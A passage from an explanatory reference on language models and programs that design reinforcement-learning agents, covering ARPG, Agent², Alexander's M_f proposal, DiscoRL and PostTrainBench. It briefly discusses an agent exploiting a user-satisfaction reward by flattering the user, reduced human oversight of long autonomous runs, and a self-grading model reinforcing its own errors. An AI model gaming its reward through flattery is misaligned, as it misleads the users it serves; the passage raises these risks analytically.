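Several systems write more than the reward. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, also has the language model choose how widely the simulator varies physical conditions during training. LIMEN, from Jaswal and colleagues (2026), searches over programs that contain both a reward and a rule for turning the simulator's state into observations. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents ARPG, which turns a written task description into a full specification, a working training environment and a trained policy.

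ARPG divides the job among several language-model agents, each with its own instructions. One reads the file that describes the robot and summarises its joints and limits. The others then work in a fixed order. For a humanoid that should walk forwards without falling, they produced:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Episodes of 16 seconds, about 60 decisions a second, a fixed forward direction, and a fall defined as a body height below 0.6 metres |
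| Objective | Move forwards while staying upright, facing ahead and not drifting sideways |
| Variables | Joint positions and speeds, and the body's height, orientation and velocity |
| Constraints | Limits on the joints, and an end to the episode after 16 seconds or a fall |
| State, action and reward | The variables as the state, a command between −1 and 1 for each joint, and a reward for forward speed with penalties |

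Before the last step, another agent puts the objective and constraints into equations. Each agent rates its confidence in its own output. If the rating is too low, a separate agent checks the output against a list of common mistakes, and the original agent tries again while the earlier results stay fixed. When the specification is complete, other agents write the code in three stages: the scene and training settings, then the actions, observations and episode endings, and finally the reward. A coding agent assembles the parts, runs them and repairs errors.

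The humanoid's reward at each decision is

forward speed − a × heading error − b × tilt − c × sideways drift − d × fall

where "fall" is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise. The weights a to d can change the best policy. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot that stands clumsily loses 0.1 points per decision. Staying up for the whole episode costs it about 10 points. If it can't yet do any better, it should fall over immediately, unless d is greater than 10. Je-Gal and colleagues report that when a sound specification still fails in training, the cause is often badly balanced weights or confused coordinates.

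### Why the order matters

Each step depends on earlier ones. A designer can't choose the variables without knowing the objective, and a reward can use only quantities that the environment provides. A program that writes the parts separately can produce code that runs without errors but describes a task no agent can learn.

Je-Gal and colleagues found such faults in specifications by two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In one of Codex's specifications for Ant, a four-legged robot, the observations gave the robot's speed relative to the direction its body faced, but the reward depended on its speed in a fixed direction, and the two match only until the robot turns. In a task where a robot arm lifts an object, Claude Code gave no reward for height until the robot had a firm grasp, so the main signal was missing while the robot learned to grasp.

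One of Claude Code's rewards for Ant shows how sensible terms can combine badly:

2 × speed × heading × uprightness + 0.8 × uprightness + 0.5 × heading + 0.4 × height − penalties

Suppose that the heading, uprightness and height scores run from 0 to 1. A robot that stands still in a perfect pose earns 1.7 points per decision. A robot still learning to walk, moving at 0.5 metres a second with all three scores at 0.5, earns 0.25 for progress and 0.85 for pose, or 1.1 in total, before any penalties. The robot would have to walk well before walking earned more than standing still. ARPG's reward for the humanoid avoids this problem by adding forward speed as a separate term.

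There is also a mathematical reason to fix the parts one at a time. Let p be the probability that a part is wrong. In each round of correction, let α be the probability that a wrong part becomes right, and β the probability that a right part becomes wrong. After one round, the probability of an error is

p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β

If the rounds continue, the share of wrong items settles at β / (α + β), so repeated correction never removes all the errors as long as it also creates some. In the researchers' audit of 60 corrections to humanoid specifications, the corrections fixed 130 of 204 faulty checklist items (α = 64%) and introduced faults into 30 of the 216 that had been right (β = 14%). If those rates stayed the same in every round, about 18% of the items would still be wrong in the end. Keeping earlier results fixed should reduce β, since a change to one part can't then disturb the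 parts before it.

The paper also offers a proof that ARPG succeeds more often than a rival, but the proof assumes that ARPG corrects errors better, which is the point in dispute. An experiment provides better evidence. When the agents wrote all the parts in parallel, with error correction still on, ARPG's code ran nearly every time, but it produced no valid specification and no successful policy for either of its two robot-arm tasks.

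### How often the policies worked

Je-Gal and colleagues tested the systems on five tasks in the robot simulator Isaac Sim. Each system attempted each task ten times, starting from scratch each time. A policy counted as a success if it passed at least 16 of 20 test episodes. The humanoid, for example, had to stay up for 16 seconds, keep its direction and average at least 0.5 metres a second. The table shows how many of the ten attempts produced code that ran and how many produced a successful policy.

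| Task | ARPG: ran / succeeded | Codex: ran / succeeded | Claude Code: ran / succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10 / 10 | 6 / 6 | 10 / 10 |
| Ant walks | 9 / 9 | 8 / 4 | 9 / 0 |
| Humanoid walks | 7 / 4 | 5 / 1 | 9 / 0 |
| Arm reaches a target | 9 / 9 | 3 / 2 | 10 / 3 |
| Arm lifts an object | 9 / 4 | 6 / 0 | 9 / 0 |

Claude Code's code ran in 90% of attempts on the Ant, humanoid and lifting tasks, but never produced a successful policy on these tasks. A designer who checked only for error messages would have judged it the best of the three on the humanoid. ARPG's policies succeeded in 40% of attempts on the humanoid and lifting tasks, although all ten of its lifting specifications met the criteria for validity. A specification that looks right to an expert therefore often fails to produce a good policy.

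The fairest comparison is between ARPG and Codex, because both used GPT-5.2, while Claude Code used Sonnet 4.6. ARPG did better on every task, but ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. Four successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 17% to 69%, and zero successes are compatible with a rate of up to 28%.

ARPG's developers wrote the criteria for a valid specification, and one researcher applied them without knowing which system had written each specification. The developers also wrote the automated policy tests. All the models are older than Opus 5, which wrote BIRD's rewards, so the coding agents' failure rates may already be out of date. The tasks are also familiar, and the language models may have learned from published specifications for them.

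People had also settled part of the humanoid problem in advance, since the task summary gave the episode length, the height that counts as a fall, the type of action and the main observations. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers gave the systems a shorter description without such details. ARPG, this time with GPT-5.0, wrote a valid specification in eight of ten attempts. Codex did so in seven, compared with one when given the detailed description. ARPG is therefore more consistent, but much of its lead on humanoid specifications disappeared when the description was short. This test didn't measure whether the resulting policies worked.

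ARPG was also faster, taking 4.5 minutes to set up the humanoid task, compared with 24.1 for Claude Code. ARPG processed far less text in total, but nearly all of Claude Code's text was stored and reused. Claude Code processed less than half as much new text as ARPG.

### Two earlier systems

ARPG grew out of *A-LAMP*, a system that Je-Gal, Yi and Lee (2025) tested on simpler problems. A-LAMP follows nearly the same order of steps, but when a task has no simulator, it also has to write the rules of the environment. The researchers ran each version 20 times per task with GPT-4o. The table shows how often the policy succeeded on the three tasks that needed a new environment.

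| Task | GPT-4o alone | A-LAMP | A-LAMP with error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which phone user transmits | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Delivering packages by drone | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| Restocking ten products | 5% | 20% | 30% |

Dividing the work into steps at least doubled the success rate. Error correction added one to three successes in 20 attempts. It also let the program ask a human expert for clarification, so some successes in the last column may have involved human help.

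The published outputs from successful attempts contain clear mistakes. One specification for the pole-balancing task requires the cart's position and velocity never to be negative, which would stop it from moving left. Another, for driving a car up a hill quickly, gives a reward of −1 per step but sets out to minimise the total reward, which would favour taking longer. Both tasks have standard environments that A-LAMP could use, so the errors probably didn't affect the training, but nothing would have caught them in a new environment.

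The phone-network task is also a doubtful test of reinforcement learning, because the choice of user at one moment has no effect on the next. The best policy is to pick the user with the fastest connection. Je-Gal and colleagues chose this simple version so that they could compare the trained policy with a known best one, and the trained policy came close to it.

*Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) starts from an environment that already works. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reads the environment's code and writes small programs that transform the observations and actions and replace the reward. It then revises these programs over several rounds, using the training results. In a second stage, the model chooses the learner's algorithm, network and settings.

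Redesigning the problem with Agent² improved the result in 83% of the combinations of task and algorithm. The largest gain was 55%, for Ant with TD3, and it came entirely from the new specification. That gain falls to 24% if the baseline is the published score for the same software, 4,823, rather than the 3,854 that the original version scored in the researchers' own run. Agent² also kept the best of several attempts at each stage, while the methods it was compared with used default settings that nobody had tuned for the task.

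According to its abstract, Agent² beat manually designed baselines on all tasks, but the paper's results include exceptions. With the SAC algorithm, for example, it scored 4,372 on Ant, while another standard library scored 5,850. The experiments show that a language model can often improve on default choices, but they don't show that it can match an expert who has worked on the same problem.

### Models that redesign their own training

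Choosing the tasks for a language model's next round of training is the equivalent of redesigning the environment. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, choose its own training tasks. The tasks are puzzles in which the model must plan routes across a grid with holes, so that several characters reach their goals without colliding or falling. A character can wait for another to pass.

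After each round of training, the model takes a fixed test and receives a breakdown of its failures, such as collisions and illegal moves, for each map size. It then sets three numbers for each of eight map sizes, from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10: the share of training puzzles of that size, the share of cells that are holes, and the share of puzzles that require waiting. A program uses these 24 numbers to generate 4,000 new puzzles for the next round. As with other training tasks, the puzzles should be neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

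The training puzzles had only two characters, while the final test had three to five. The table shows the share of valid solutions.

| Characters | Before training | Trained with random settings | Trained with the model's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 40% | 52% |
| 4 | 3% | 27% | 33% |
| 5 | 1% | 15% | 19% |

Most of the improvement came from training itself, and the model's choices added between 4 and 11 percentage points over random settings. Random settings are an easy baseline to beat, since a person who looked at the failures would also avoid the worst choices. The trained model also did better than much larger ones, such as GPT-5.4, which found valid solutions to 33% of the puzzles with three characters. But the larger models only solved the puzzles, without any training on them, so this comparison doesn't measure their ability to design training.

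Chen and colleagues found that the partly trained model chose better settings than the original version. Training on the puzzles apparently improved its ability to diagnose its own weaknesses. The most successful changes addressed specific failures and kept the settings that already worked. The researchers tried six combinations of background information and adopted the one that worked best, which included design advice, a record of earlier rounds and an explanation of the reward.

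### What people supplied

The systems differ most in how much of the problem existed before the language model started work.

| System | What the language model wrote | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka and similar methods in BIRD | The reward | The simulator, task description, observations, actions, episode endings, learner and success score |
| RDA and ERA-U | The reward and the ratings of each policy | The same apart from the success score, plus the recordings and the judge's instructions |
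| ARPG | The observations, actions, reward, episode endings and training settings | The task description, robot file, physics simulator, its documentation, the checklists and the success tests |
| A-LAMP | The observations, actions and reward, and the environment's rules where none existed | The task description with its figures, the type of algorithm, the success criteria and any clarifications |
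| Agent² | New observations, actions and reward, then the learner's algorithm, network and settings | A working environment with its code, the task description, a choice of algorithms and example settings |
| The puzzle trainer of Chen and colleagues | Three settings for each map size | The puzzle generator, reward, validity checks, tests and design advice |

In every case, people chose the task and decided how to judge the final result. RDA and ERA-U replace the success score with a model's ratings during the search, but the researchers still needed the benchmark scores and their own viewing to check whether those ratings were good.

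Some methods for training language models leave even the grading to a model. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds. In one, several models train together and set each other problems or give each other feedback. In the other, which includes work from 2026, a single model proposes the tasks, attempts them and evaluates its own answers. This removes most of the human labour, but also the independent check. A model that calculates 17 × 6 as 112 can set that question, answer 112 and mark its answer correct, and training will then strengthen the error. The grid puzzles avoid this problem because a program can test every route against the rules without relying on the model's judgment. A person had to write those rules first, and for a task like scratching a patient's arm, the rules would have to include a limit on force.

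## What would count as a machine designing a learning agent

Language models can already write rewards, observations and training code. Whether a model that does this has designed a learning agent depends on the definition of designing. One definition comes from a dispute over how much a machine can achieve through reward alone.

### Reward is enough, and a reply

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, puts forward a hypothesis that describes intelligence and its abilities as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment" (quoted in Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough*, 2021). For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for pleasing its user would have to recognise food, understand requests and cope with unfamiliar kitchens. The paper applies this reasoning to knowledge and learning, perception,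 social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation. It then makes a much bolder claim than the reward hypothesis, conjecturing that a powerful enough reinforcement learning agent could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which covers the whole range of human intellectual abilities.

In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Samuel Alexander reads the argument that reward is enough for AGI as an induction from six abilities to all abilities. He tests it on an ability outside the six, designing reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so an AGI should be able to do it too. If reward is enough for AGI, it must therefore be enough to teach an agent to design agents.

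Alexander uses "designing" to mean writing the code of another agent, as an agent might write a poem. An agent that updates its own behaviour from experience is not designing an agent, just as someone slightly changed by reading a book has not designed a human being. By this definition, a model that wrote the learning program for its successor would be designing an agent, but the small model that chose its own training puzzles in Chen and colleagues' experiment was not.

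Alexander combines his question with a second one, whether people can design good enough agents in the first place.

| Can reinforcement learning learn to design agents? | Can people design good enough agents? | What follows, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Strong evidence for the conjecture |
| Yes | No | Reinforcement learning is not a practical route to AGI for people |
| No | Yes | Reinforcement learning can't lead to AGI |
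| No | No | Reinforcement learning is not a practical route to AGI for people |

Only the third combination would refute the conjecture, and only if AGI has to include every human intellectual ability. The second seems less hopeless than Alexander suggests, because the route might be practical if people could build a mediocre agent that designed a better one. He doesn't predict which combination is true, but he suggests that sceptics who once said computers would never master chess or Go could now claim instead that "computers will never master designing RL agents", which he considers easier to defend.

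### An environment that pays for good designs

To find out whether reward can teach design, someone needs an environment that rewards it. Alexander proposes one, which he calls M_f. The letter f stands for any function that takes an agent's code and returns a number for how good that agent is. The environment repeats these steps:

1. It picks a pseudo-random number k.
2. It asks the agent being trained, the parent, to use k keystrokes to write a child agent and a mathematical proof that the child is an agent.
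3. It calculates f for the child. If the parent hasn't written a valid child and proof, the result is −1.
4. It gives the parent this number as a reward, and starts again.

In an earlier version of the paper, Alexander adds that all other keystrokes earn zero, and that a parent must pad the remaining keystrokes if it finishes early. In his imagined run, the parent types gibberish for many rounds. Then, by luck, it submits a child that always takes action 0, with a one-line proof, and earns 0.000000000013 points.

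The fixed length stops the parent from earning more by submitting children faster. Suppose a trivial child takes 10 keystrokes and scores 1, while any better child takes at least 100 and scores at most 2. If the parent could choose the length, it could earn 100 points in 1,000 keystrokes by submitting 100 trivial children, but at most 20 by submitting ten better ones. When every submission takes k keystrokes, the parent can raise its reward only by raising f.

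The proof protects the environment from programs that never finish. An agent must produce an action after every possible history, but a program can loop forever, and a measure that runs it may then get stuck too. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is an agent. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, so Alexander requires the parent to supply one. As a result, the parent can't submit a good agent unless it can prove that the agent always responds. An engineer could avoid this by limiting each child's computing steps per move and substituting a default action when they run out.

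Neither the proof nor the step limit shows that the child can learn. Alexander defines an agent as any function from histories to actions, so the child that always takes action 0 counts as an agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent. Because the notion of an agent is so loose, f has to distinguish a learner from a fixed rule.

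M_f also has an extremely sparse reward. With 30 keys, the chance of typing any particular 50-character submission at random is about 1 in 10⁷⁴. Many submissions would be valid, but too few for random typing to have a realistic chance of producing the first one. A parent that had already learned to write code from human examples would have a far better chance, as language models do in other training tasks, but its success would be weaker evidence that reward alone was enough.

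### What makes one agent better than another

Everything now depends on f. Alexander complains that Silver and his co-authors never say how to measure whether an agent is "sufficiently powerful". The best-known candidate is the measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter based these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

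The measure gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

No program can calculate Υ exactly, because it would have to find the shortest description of each environment. That means ruling out every shorter candidate, but some candidates run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Researchers have proposed computable approximations of Υ, and Alexander suggests trying them as f.

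A deeper difficulty is that K depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose f uses two tasks. In the first, two levers give almost equal rewards, so it is best to settle on one quickly. The second is a maze with a small reward nearby and a large one far away. Design A commits to the first action that gives a reward, and design B explores for a long time before committing. Reference machine 1 needs 3 bits to describe the lever task and 5 to describe the maze, and machine 2 needs 5 and 3.

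| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with the levers | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reward in the maze | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score on machine 1 (weights 1/8 and 1/32) | **0.119** | 0.100 |
| Score on machine 2 (weights 1/32 and 1/8) | 0.053 | **0.119** |

The same two designs rank in opposite orders on machines 1 and 2. Design A scores higher only if the levers have more than two-thirds of the total weight. A parent in M_f would therefore learn to write hasty agents under one measure and patient agents under the other.

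By a standard theorem, switching machines changes every K by at most a constant number of bits, which limits how much the choice of machine matters. But a constant of ten bits still allows a weight to change by a factor of about 1,000. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any policy a computer can carry out, some choice of weights puts that policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Other weights put AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score under the original weights, arbitrarily close to the minimum. One of their constructions gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently stops giving reward once an agent departs from a chosen policy. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

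Others object to the preference for simplicity. Alexander noted in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

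In practice, f would probably be an average over a finite list of tasks, which avoids K but requires someone to choose the list. But if the corridor is on the list, a child with the rule "left without the parcel, right with it" gets a perfect score there without learning anything. To reward learning, f has to score children on tasks that the parent couldn't have anticipated.

Writing f therefore specifies an MDP one level up. The state is k and the text typed so far, the actions are keystrokes, the reward is f, and an episode ends after k keystrokes. The reward still needs careful design, because a faulty f can make a bad child the highest-scoring submission, just as the bonus at cell 1 made shuttling the best policy.

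### Objections and a regress

Alexander considers several objections to his challenge, including that designing agents takes too much time and computing power. Silver and his co-authors limit their hypothesis to agents that must act in real time with limited computing power, such as an animal deciding whether to run from a lion. Alexander answers that an AGI should match what people can do on a sabbatical or in a large, well-funded team, as long as it gets similar resources. This answers the objection in principle, but these demands would still make an experiment hard to interpret. If measuring one child takes an hour, a million submissions take 114 years in sequence. A parent's failure after a few thousand attempts would therefore be weak evidence about whether reward is enough.

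Another objection is that evolution has already produced designers of agents, through something like reward. Alexander replies that evolution selects among random mutations and gives no organism a reward. He also doubts that anyone could reduce fitness to a number. A mutation that increases both fertility and sensitivity to heat may look successful for generations, until a heat wave kills all the descendants. Vamplew and colleagues, however, describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness. Even if Alexander is right, evolution shows that a process without a designer can produce designers, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do so with a practical amount of resources.

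A simpler trick would be to pick an existing agent and reward the parent for typing that agent's code exactly. Alexander rejects this because it requires no ingenuity, and compares it to teaching one fixed chess strategy and calling it chess. He is right, and the example suggests that a machine should count as designing an agent only if a person could write the reward without already having the design. He also considers rewarding an agent for typing its own code, but doubts that this is possible. He speculates informally that if an agent knew its own code and knew that the code always produced an action, it could predict its next action and then do something else, which is a contradiction.

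Finally, reinforcement learning might help indirectly, by producing a better chip or programming language that people then use to build an AGI. Alexander replies that the inventor of the sail doesn't get the credit for discovering America. This reply settles who deserves the credit, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how much work is left for people.

Once an agent learns chess, its supporters should also show that it can design an agent that learns chess, then an agent that designs such designers, and so on without end. Alexander hopes that M_f could cut this regress short, but it does so only if f rewards children for being good designers. M_f would then have to be one of the tests inside f, making the definition circular. M_f could instead be defined in levels, but testing time would grow quickly. If testing an ordinary child takes a minute, and testing a designer means testing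 1,000 of its children, then testing one designer takes about 17 hours and testing one designer of designers takes nearly two years.

Requiring a machine to design agents that can design further agents, and so on without end, sets a standard of proof that people couldn't meet either. Nobody asks a researcher to show that their students' students can design agents. Success at one or two levels, on unfamiliar tasks, would be good evidence of a general ability to design.

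Alexander proposes running existing learners in M_f but reports no such experiment. Good children would support the conjecture. He says that children better than their parents might even mark "the beginning of the singularity", though he doubts this would happen. He also warns that an agent with a high f may not succeed in M_f, since it can do well on average and still be a poor designer.

### One number, or several

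Other critics of *Reward is enough* attack the reward itself. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Roitblat calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says the paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single number can be enough for abilities such as imitation, but argue that much of intelligence consists of balancing conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum can't represent every balance.

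Their point applies to f. Suppose one child scores 1 on the first of two tasks and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If f is a weighted sum of the scores and the weights add up to 1, one of the two specialists always gets at least 0.5, so f never chooses the generalist. An f that returned each child's lower score would choose the generalist and still produce a single number, so the fault in this example lies in adding the scores. But a single number can't capture some preferences, such as one that gives the first objective absolute priority and uses the second only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues recommend keeping the objectives separate, which also lets an agent adapt quickly when the priorities change.

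### Rewards grounded in experience

Silver and Sutton, who had co-written the original hypothesis four years earlier, proposed a way to supply the rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that agents trained on human judgements can't discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. An expert who rates a cake recipe is predicting how the cake will turn out, whereas someone who eats the cake can report whether it was good. Silver and Sutton call rewards "grounded" when they measure consequences, and their other examples include exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels.

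A single grounded signal would make a poor assistant, so they suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Optimisation then happens at two levels. The agent maximises the combined signals, and the system uses feedback on the user's satisfaction to adjust how the network combines them.

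The adaptive reward that Silver and Sutton propose would automate much of reward design, but someone still has to choose the available signals and the form of the feedback. An agent could also exploit the top-level goal of satisfying the user, because a user may be satisfied with a fitness coach that flatters them. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards gradually as they notice problems, but concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. The proposal is a sketch, with no experiment to test the adaptive reward.

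Grounded rewards could also supply f. For example, a parent that designs language tutors could earn reward based on how well the tutors' pupils do in exams. A fixed rule would be less likely to satisfy this measure than to satisfy a short list of simulated tasks, but each reward would take months to arrive.

### Four degrees of automation

"Designing a learning agent" covers jobs of very different sizes. The following division into four degrees is this reference's own.

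| Degree | What the machine does | Example in the corridor | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tuning settings | Chooses values such as the learning rate or network size | Finds the learning rate that leads to the most deliveries | The algorithm, the list of settings, the problem and the success measure |
| 2. Finding a learning rule | Works out how experience should change a policy | Finds a rule that learns quickly in thousands of different corridors | The range of possible rules, the training tasks and the success measure |
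| 3. Building a whole training pipeline to a given target | Writes the specification and the learner, runs the training and fixes what fails | Receives the target "deliver 95 parcels out of 100" and produces a robot that meets it | The target, the test and the resources |
| 4. Choosing the problem and the success measure | Decides what is worth learning and how to judge it | Decides that the building needs parcel deliveries, and whether speed matters more than safety | Resources and permission, and perhaps a very broad purpose |

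Tuning barely counts as designing in Alexander's sense, because people have already written nearly all of the agent's code. The second and third degrees can meet his definition, and M_f could in principle test for both. It can't test for the fourth, because someone fixes f before the parent starts typing. Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward comes closer to the fourth degree, since the system chooses which signals to pursue, but the user still sets the goal and judges the result. The fourth degree is also the hardest to verify, because people need their own standard to judge whether a machine has chosen a good problem. If they train the machine to meet that standard, they are again supplying the success measure.

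## How far machines now design learning agents

Programs already tune learning agents, discover learning rules and build training pipelines, which are the first three of the four degrees of automation. There is much less evidence that they can do the fourth, choosing the problem. Every result depends on decisions people made beforehand. Some were technically necessary, while others only made the test fair or affordable.

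### Tuning settings

The simplest way to automate tuning is random search, which trains an agent with each of many random combinations of settings and keeps the best. Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, tunes the settings while the agents train. Several agents train side by side with different settings. At regular intervals, the worst agents copy the networks and settings of the best ones, change the settings slightly and continue training.

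For example, four corridor robots might start with learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. After a thousand episodes, they deliver 10%, 60%, 85% and 0% of their parcels. The fourth robot then copies the third one's policy and continues with a learning rate of 0.08 or 0.12. It doesn't have to start from scratch, and its learning rate can keep changing during training. The weakness is that the method favours settings that improve performance before the next comparison.

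Researchers later extended automatic search to the choice of algorithm, the network and sometimes parts of the specification, and called this automated reinforcement learning, or AutoRL. People usually listed the settings to search, their ranges and the score to maximise. A search needs a score, but a person doesn't have to choose the settings. In Agent², a language model chose them. Tuning has since become a minor part of what coding agents do. In the experiments below, agents adjust learning rates and batch sizes without anyone telling them which values to try.

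### Finding a learning rule

People invented the learning rule that moves the estimate v(s) towards r + γv(s′). *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) asked whether a program could use data to find alternatives to such basic ideas. A Google DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) took this much further in *Nature* with DiscoRL, a rule in the form of a neural network.

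The method is a kind of meta-learning, with one learning process inside another. In the inner loop, each agent plays in its own environment and changes its network weights θ to reduce a loss L, a number that training tries to make small. People normally write the formula for the loss. In DiscoRL, a second network, the meta-network, calculates the loss from the agent's predictions and rewards. The outer loop then changes the meta-network's weights η so that agents who learn with it perform better:

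inner loop: θ ← θ − α × ∂L/∂θ

outer loop: η ← η + β × ∂J/∂η

J is the agents' performance after they have learned, and α and β are step sizes. The derivative ∂J/∂η, called the meta-gradient, estimates how a small change in the rule would affect that performance.

A toy calculation shows how the outer loop works. Suppose an agent consists of a single number θ, and its return is 1 − (θ − 1)², which is highest at θ = 1. The agent starts at θ = 0, where the slope of the return is 2, and its rule is to move θ by η times the slope. With η = 0.1, one step takes it to θ = 0.2, for a return of 0.36. The return after one step is 1 − (2η − 1)², which has a slope of 4 − 8η with respect to η. At η = 0.1 this slope is 3.2, so the outer loop raises η. With an outer step size of β = 0.05, η becomes 0.26, and an agent that starts again from zero reaches θ = 0.52 and a return of 0.77. Further rounds bring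 η towards 0.5, where a single step takes the agent to θ = 1.

In this example, η is a step size, so the outer loop is only tuning. In DiscoRL, η is all the weights of a neural network, which can express far more varied rules. The weights start at random, so the first rule is useless. Hundreds of agents then learn in parallel with the same rule, and the outer loop combines what it learns from all of them.

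DiscoRL also leaves open what the agents should predict. A standard agent predicts something a person has defined, such as the return that will follow an action. DiscoRL's agents output additional predictions with no fixed meaning, and the meta-network determines how to train and use them. Oh and colleagues later found that these predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's policy would be.

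The researchers trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it without changes on two unfamiliar sets of tasks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those tasks to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that the rule beat the best existing algorithms on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. The results on unseen games are stronger evidence than the Atari scores, because the outer loop had optimised the rule on Atari, and the unseen games have very different observations and actions. The rule also worked for agents with far larger networks than those used to discover it, and it improved as the researchers added more varied environments.

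People still made three important choices:

- They selected the training environments, each of which came with observations, actions and a reward. A program could generate environments instead, so this was a matter of convenience.
- They decided what information the meta-network receives and what its output controls. Every search needs some limits, but these limits also exclude any idea that doesn't fit the chosen form.
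- They defined J. An outer loop can't run without some measure of success, although that measure doesn't have to be an agent's score in a game.

A better rule can't fix a bad reward. With the faulty bonus at cell 1, the corridor robot would only learn to shuttle sooner. The meta-gradient also improves the rule through many small changes, so it may miss a good rule that is very different from the current one.

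Language models offer another way to search, because they can rewrite an algorithm's code in a single step. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to games where players have hidden information. In AlphaEvolve, language models write programs and an evolutionary search selects among them. A standard method for these games records how much better each unused action would have done (its regret) and shifts towards actions with high regret. AlphaEvolve found a variant, VAD-CFR, that adjusts how fast old regrets lose their weight according to how much the regrets fluctuate. VAD-CFR outperformed the best existing methods, and people can read it as ordinary code. It is less clear which kind of search works better in general, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*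 that researchers had hardly compared the approaches.

### Ten hours to train a language model

The third degree is building a whole training pipeline to meet a given target. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking coding agents to post-train a base model, which is a language model that has had only its initial training on text. Each agent received the model, a benchmark, internet access, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours, but no starter code, training data or settings. The four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations.

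In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming ability of Gemma-3-4B, which initially solved none of the test problems. The agent found a dataset online, filtered out examples that resembled the test and began training on about 203,000 examples. Training timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and fixed a missing configuration file. That model solved 29% of the problems, and a last round of training raised the figure to 37%.

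Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score in March 2026. The table compares its models with the base models and with their developers' official post-trained versions.

| Benchmark | Base models | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
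| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| **Weighted average** | **7.5%** | **23.2%** | **51.1%** |

Much of the agents' progress came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. On the science test, random guessing would score 25%, so a base model that scores 8.5% must often be giving answers that the grader can't read. When the researchers put a few worked examples in the base models' prompts, the average score rose to 18.1% without any training. The best agent's ten hours of work raised the average only about five points above that. On school mathematics and programming, the prompted base models did better than the ones Opus 4.6 had trained.

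Official post-training uses thousands of processor-hours and teams of experts, so part of the official models' lead over the agents' models comes from the budget. But official models have to be good at many things, while each agent trained a model for a single test, which helps explain why agents sometimes won. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version.

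Agents on PostTrainBench were free to choose their training method, and nearly all chose supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 did so on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. A good score therefore shows that an agent can train a model, but usually gives little evidence of whether it can design a reinforcement learning system.

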